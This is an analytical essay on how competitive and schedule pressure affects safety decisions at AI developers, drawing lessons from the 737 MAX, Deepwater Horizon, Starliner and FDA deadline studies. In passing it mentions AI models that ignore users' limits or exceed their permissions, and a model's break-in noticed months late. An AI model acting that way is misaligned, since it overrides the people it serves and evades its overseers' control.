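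An agreement to slow down would face practical problems. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he preferred the idea of pacing to a pause. If developers can't agree on how capable their models are, they can't tell who has broken the agreement. Participants in the same discussion also asked whether Chinese companies would slow down too, and how far a long pause would set back medical advances. thezvi adds that new models from Google and Meta could make agreement harder by bringing more companies into close competition. Some analysts told Reuters that no leading developer would slow down if doing so gave its rivals an advantage.

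### Telling restraint from a cheap delay

A delay that risks a large loss is better evidence of restraint than one for which the company gives up little, so it would help to know what each delay cost. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $5.6 billion a month. If, for example, holding a new model back for a month cost it 5% of that month's sales, it would lose $280 million, only about 0.2% of its cash and short-term investments. The more serious loss would be customers who moved to a rival during that month and stayed there.

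By this standard, OpenAI may have given up fairly little by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, since it still had a new model to sell and a model that ignores its users' limits might have annoyed customers anyway. The pauses in training were probably a bigger loss, because a company can't easily recover lost training time, and OpenAI complained of the competitive disadvantage. The size of that loss depends on whether the computers stood idle or did other useful work, such as running models for customers. Anthropic's six-week delay to its latest training doesn't count as restraint, since the company said the delay had nothing to do with safety incidents.

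A company's position in the race also matters. Anthropic restricted Mythos when the model appeared to be well ahead of its rivals at finding security holes. The decision is to Anthropic's credit, but it also fits the racing model, in which a team with a long lead can be careful and still stay ahead. Waiting would be stronger evidence of caution if the company were level with its rivals or behind them.

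A developer's commitment to a launch condition is tested hardest when a rival releases a better model during the delay. Suppose a developer announces on 1 March that it will hold back its new model until outside testers have failed to get past its safeguards for 30 days in a row. On 10 March a competitor launches a better model, and on 20 March a tester gets past the safeguards, so the count starts again. If the developer still waits, it has put safety ahead of its market position. If it decides on 21 March that 20 days were enough, the public can see that competition changed its mind, but only because the developer stated the condition before it knew a rival would overtake it.

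## Schedule pressure in other engineering programmes

Engineers in older industries have also had to approve dangerous products while a rival was ahead or money was running out. When such a programme fails badly, an official inquiry can demand the contracts, emails and test records. Such inquiries examined Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and Boeing's Starliner spacecraft. Researchers have also compared approvals of new medicines made just before a deadline with those made at other times.

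### The 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its short-haul jet. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft to replace the 737, a design from the 1960s. The following summer American Airlines ordered 260 jets from Airbus, and within weeks Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), a congressional inquiry found that competition with the A320neo had put Boeing under significant pressure and led it to cut costs.

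The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on a single sensor. On 29 October 2018 a false reading from that sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the software kept pushing the nose down until the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 much the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

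Pilot training was one safety step that was weakened. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* explains that the MAX was cheaper for airlines if their pilots didn't need extra simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if its pilots did need it, or at least $200 million on an order of 200. Anything that made the MAX seem different from older 737s put this money at risk, and Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a false activation. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) records that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to do so in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic.

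Certification was the other weak point. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have refused to approve the MAX, but it lets selected employees on Boeing's payroll do much of the checking on its behalf. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), some of these employees failed to alert the FAA to possible safety problems, and FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show how many gave in to the pressure, and without a similar survey at Airbus, it's unclear whether 39% was unusual.

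After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, in effect accepting the risk for a few months. The Ethiopian crash came before the fix was ready. Regulators then grounded the MAX, for 20 months in the United States, which cost Boeing around $20 billion. That is about 100 times what the training discount would have cost on 200 aircraft.

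Democratic staff wrote the House report, so it is partly a political document, but they worked from some 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this as a reason to change the rules, since two aircraft of a compliant design had crashed in less than five months.

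### The pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon was finishing an exploratory well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The well was almost six weeks late and more than $58 million over budget. Fred Bartlit, chief counsel to the national commission that later investigated the spill, said drilling cost about $1.5 million a day, according to Facing South's *Spill panel* (2010).

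BP planned to plug the well and leave it so that another rig could come later to produce oil. Until then, cement at the bottom had to keep oil and gas out. The crew checked the cement with a negative pressure test. They replaced some of the heavy drilling fluid with lighter seawater, which lowered the pressure inside the well below that of the surrounding rock. They then released the remaining pressure and watched the gauges. The pressure would stay at zero if the cement was sound, and rise if something was leaking in.

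On 20 April the pressure rose more than once during the test. The crew then checked a different pipe leading into the well, saw nothing flowing from it, and decided that the first reading was false and the test had succeeded. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Gulf oil spill*, they attributed the reading to a "bladder effect", which investigators could find nobody in the industry to confirm. That night gas reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days.

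The crew had found a reason to doubt the cement, but they doubted the gauge instead. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) points out that the team had already concluded that the cementing had gone well, which may have inclined them to do so. BP had also sent home contractors who were standing by to test the cement in another way. Their fee would have been $128,000, but if the test had taken half a day, the lost rig time would have cost about $750,000.

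BP's managers on the rig and the crew, who worked for the rig's owner, Transocean, could each have stopped the work. A federal regulator had approved BP's plan for plugging the well and could have refused it. But according to ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation*, no regulation specified how to carry out the pressure test or what counted as passing. To continue past a written limit, such as "stop if the pressure rises again after we release it", the crew would have had to explain why they were breaking a rule, instead of only agreeing among themselves on what the reading meant.

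The investigators disagreed about how much the schedule mattered. Bartlit said his team had not seen "a single instance" of anyone consciously choosing money over safety, but later added that at $1.5 million a day, "money enters in". Senator Bob Graham, who co-chaired the commission, saw a "compulsion" to finish the well. The commission took a middle position, finding that many of the decisions that raised the risk had clearly saved the companies time and money, "whether purposeful or not". This is easier to defend than either man's remark, since people can respond to a daily cost without ever deciding to put money ahead of safety. *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout* (Moritis, 2011) reports that the commission identified poor management at BP, Transocean and the cementing contractor, Halliburton, as the root cause.

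### Starliner and the second provider

In 2014 NASA hired two companies to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, so that it would still have one spacecraft if the other was late or out of service. Boeing's contract was worth $4.2 billion and SpaceX's $2.6 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Both contracts were fixed-price, so Boeing had to pay most of the extra cost of its delays, which passed $2 billion in 2025. Each delay also left NASA dependent on SpaceX alone.

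Starliner took off with two astronauts on 5 June 2024. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. The crew and ground controllers got four of them working again, and Starliner docked. Thrusters had also failed on both earlier test flights, which were uncrewed (The Space Review). According to NASASpaceflight (2026), engineers had not traced these earlier faults to their root causes, and the propulsion system had operated outside the limits Boeing had qualified it for. This failure in the safety process resembles NASA's handling of the Shuttle's O-rings and foam.

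NASA could have refused to launch, but a report its investigators finished in November 2025 found that its commercial crew programme had "prioritized provider success over technical rigor", as quoted by SpaceQ. The investigators also described staff worn down by several years of always being close to a launch. NASA had left much of the engineering to Boeing under the fixed-price arrangement. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, concluded that the agency therefore lacked the knowledge to certify the spacecraft with confidence.

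After weeks of ground tests, NASA later refused to fly the two astronauts home on Starliner. It brought the capsule back empty, and they returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. Starliner landed safely, so they would probably have survived the trip. That doesn't show that the refusal was a mistake, just as safe shuttle flights with damaged O-rings didn't show that launching was right.

The clearest effect of the pressure came after the docking. NASA's rules define a Type A mishap, the most serious kind, partly as one that costs at least $2 million. The Starliner mishap cost about $200 million, yet NASA did not apply the label until February 2026. Isaacman blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing in the programme, according to ClickOrlando (2026). In NASA's announcement, he said that the wish for two providers had influenced decisions "especially during and immediately after the mission".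 The investigators had finished before Isaacman took office, which makes it less likely that their findings reflect any bias against Boeing from his two flights on SpaceX's spacecraft.

This case should worry anyone who relies on thresholds. NASA had a numerical rule and the cost was a hundred times the limit, but people who had a reason not to apply the rule held off for 20 months.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

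In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Until 1992 the FDA had no binding deadline for its reviews, and patients and drug companies complained that it was too slow. Under a law passed that year, companies pay fees that fund more reviewers, and in return the FDA aims to review nine in ten applications by a deadline. The deadline is six months for urgently needed drugs, and for others it was 12 months at first and later 10. If the FDA missed its targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees.

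Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008), writing in the New England Journal of Medicine, compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time. They found that 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline, compared with 3% of the others, later either left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind that a label can carry.

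The FDA replied that it couldn't reproduce these figures. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, an FDA official said that the vast majority of new drugs won approval at or just before the deadline, and that the differences between the two data sets weren't small. Carpenter then corrected his data. He admitted missing four or five warnings, but said that the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others.

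These percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If deadlines made no difference, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But the result depends on how a few drugs are classified. If three of the 13 problem drugs belonged in the other group, the rates would be 12% and 6%, and chance could easily explain the gap. The two sides evidently sorted the drugs differently, since 88 out of 314 is far from a vast majority.

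In a larger follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first confirmed that the deadlines had changed the timing of the FDA's decisions. An urgently needed drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in the eighth. Before the law, there was no sixth-month peak.

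They then studied the later history of 337 drugs. The odds of a new black box warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. If 4% of other drugs received a new black box warning, for example, about 12% of the drugs approved near a deadline would receive one.

Carpenter and colleagues still found a deadline effect after checking whether difficult drugs simply take longer to review. Reviewers might approve the easy drugs early and keep a doubtful one until the last week, in which case the drug's difficulty would explain both the late approval and the later warning. To test this, they allowed for the disease, how new the treatment was and the company's experience. They also compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved at the same stage of review before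 the law existed. If difficulty alone were to blame, the earlier drugs should have had just as many problems.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli found several clear errors in the 2012 data and objected that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting the data and including those explanations, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Two of the three had signed the FDA's letter about the first study, so they, like Carpenter, were defending an earlier position.

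Evidence from a different kind of deadline slightly favours Carpenter. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved at these times had more adverse effects, including deaths. The date doesn't make a drug more dangerous, so the drug's difficulty is a less likely explanation here, although companies might time their applications in ways that affect the result.

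The FDA could always have avoided a hurried approval by missing the deadline. But a late approval can also harm patients by leaving them without a treatment that works. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may still do more good than harm.

### How AI developers compare

| | 737 MAX | Deepwater Horizon | Starliner | Drug approvals | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the deadline | A rival's aircraft | The daily cost of drilling | A fixed price and NASA's wish for two providers | A law, with fees at stake | Rivals' releases, customers and investors |
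| Outside authority to refuse | The FAA, partly through Boeing's own staff | A federal regulator | NASA, which was also the customer | The FDA, which itself faces the deadline | Usually none before release |
| Agreed safety standard | Certification rules | None for the test that the crew misread | NASA's rules for carrying crew | Safe and effective in trials | None; each developer writes its own |
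| Visibility of failure | Immediate | Immediate once gas reached the rig | Immediate | Often years | From hours to months |
| Ability to withdraw the product | Grounding | None after the blowout | The crew could return on another spacecraft | Recall, after patients have taken the drug | About a day if the developer hosts the model; impossible for downloaded copies |
| Time between reviews | About four years between 737 models | Hours or days between steps | Two years or more between test flights | Six to 12 months for each drug | About two months between models |

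The Boeing 737 MAX programme is the closest match to frontier AI development. Boeing, like OpenAI and Anthropic, was competing against a rival with a similar product, and its own employees did much of the checking. The Boeing employees who represented the FAA were in much the same position as a safety researcher whose manager wants to ship the model. They had formal authority to act for the regulator, but many still felt pressured.

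The MAX also resembles a new AI model in that it revised a product already on the market. Boeing applied for an amended certificate, so the FAA concentrated on what had changed since the previous 737. This approach is risky because a change that looks minor when reviewers first see it may grow afterwards. After Boeing first described MCAS to the FAA, it changed the software so that it could move the tail about four times as far. The shortcuts that OpenAI's framework and the EU's Code allow for models similar to earlier ones could let through a change like this if nobody noticed that a small feature had become powerful.

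In other ways AI developers are worse off than Boeing was. The FAA did its job badly, but it had the power to refuse the MAX. It also had a standard that a failure which could destroy an aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, so investigators could say that Boeing's analysis of MCAS had been wrong. Outsiders have no such standard for an AI developer's safeguards. Failures of AI models can also be harder to see. After two similar crashes within five months, it was obvious to the public that something was wrong with the MAX, whereas Anthropic took about three months to notice its model's break-in of April 2026.

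AI developers can withdraw a model that runs on their own servers much faster than Boeing could repair a fleet, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. They can also move their deadlines more easily. Boeing had sold thousands of MAX aircraft before any airline flew one and could hardly have cancelled the programme, whereas OpenAI could drop GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch. But a new model arrives about every two months, so the people who approve releases face schedule pressure far more often than Boeing's engineers did.

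For training and internal testing, Deepwater Horizon is a better comparison than the 737 MAX because the harm came during the work itself, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face. The most useful precaution is to set the pass mark before running the test. OpenAI does this for its capability tests, but a developer also needs to write down in advance what would make it discard a bad result. Otherwise a tired team can decide that an alarming score was a fault in the grading software, much as the drilling crew blamed the gauge.

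The drug studies are relevant to proposals to license AI models. A licensing body would probably have deadlines, because developers would object to waiting indefinitely. Its reviewers might then hurry, as the FDA's seem to have done. The body could require a written reason for any approval in the last week before a deadline, or extend the deadline automatically when new safety evidence arrives late.

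### Why inquiries overstate pressure

Official inquiries usually follow accidents. Programmes that were under as much schedule pressure but did not fail seldom get an inquiry, so no one examines their emails. This selection makes schedule pressure look more dangerous than the evidence can show it to be.

Suppose that 80 out of 100 engineering programmes are under heavy schedule pressure, and that 5% of programmes end in disaster whether or not they are under pressure. Four of the five failed programmes were then under heavy pressure, as were 76 of the 95 successful ones. Both shares are 80%, because pressure makes no difference to the failure rate in this example. Someone who read only investigations of the five failures would not see the figure for successful programmes, and might conclude that pressure causes most disasters.

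If pressure tripled the risk, from 2% to 6%, heavy pressure would appear in about 92% of failures instead of 80%. With only a handful of accidents to study, nobody could reliably tell these two cases apart.

SpaceX had the same customer as Boeing's Starliner programme and the same kind of fixed-price contract, but less money. According to NASA OIG, the agency's inspector general, SpaceX won certification in 2020 and has since completed 12 crewed missions, while Boeing's delays reached six years. A fixed price therefore can't explain Starliner's failure on its own. Similarly, the Airbus A320neo competed with the 737 MAX but did not have a similar pair of crashes in its early years. Both comparisons are imperfect, because SpaceX had already been flying a cargo capsule to the station and Airbus had a head start. With only one failure and one success in each case, the difference could also be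 luck.

Investigators also know that the project ended in an accident, so they look back for decisions that saved time, and every large project contains plenty of them. The same evidence can even support opposite conclusions. Michigan Public (2026) reports Isaacman's view that more than 30 launch attempts had led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". But when an attempt doesn't end in a launch, somebody called it off or something prevented it, so the same number could show that people at NASA and Boeing were often willing to stop. Witnesses also have a reason to blame the schedule, because they then don't have to blame themselves or a colleague.

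The record can also omit near misses caused by schedule pressure, because there may be no inquiry if the organisation doesn't classify them as serious. This nearly happened with Starliner. NASA didn't charter its independent investigation until February 2025, eight months after the thrusters failed.

Inquiries are most convincing when they connect a particular cost to a particular safety step. Boeing's promise to Southwest meant that Boeing would lose money if simulator training was required, and Boeing avoided requiring it. This is much stronger evidence than a general finding that a company had a culture of rushing, which an inquiry could probably make about many successful companies. Similarly, David Robinson's remark that OpenAI "sprints" between launches is evidence about culture, but a contract that cut a customer's price whenever safety testing delayed a model would give outsiders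 stronger evidence.

Researchers could in principle copy the drug study by comparing models released soon after a rival's with models released at other times. If 15% of the hurried releases and 5% of the others later had a serious problem, as in Carpenter's corrected figures, they would need about 140 releases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A developer that released a model every 53 days would take about 40 years to produce all 280. Researchers could get an answer sooner by counting smaller, more frequent failures, such as models exceeding their permissions, but only if developers recorded these in the same way and let outsiders see the counts.
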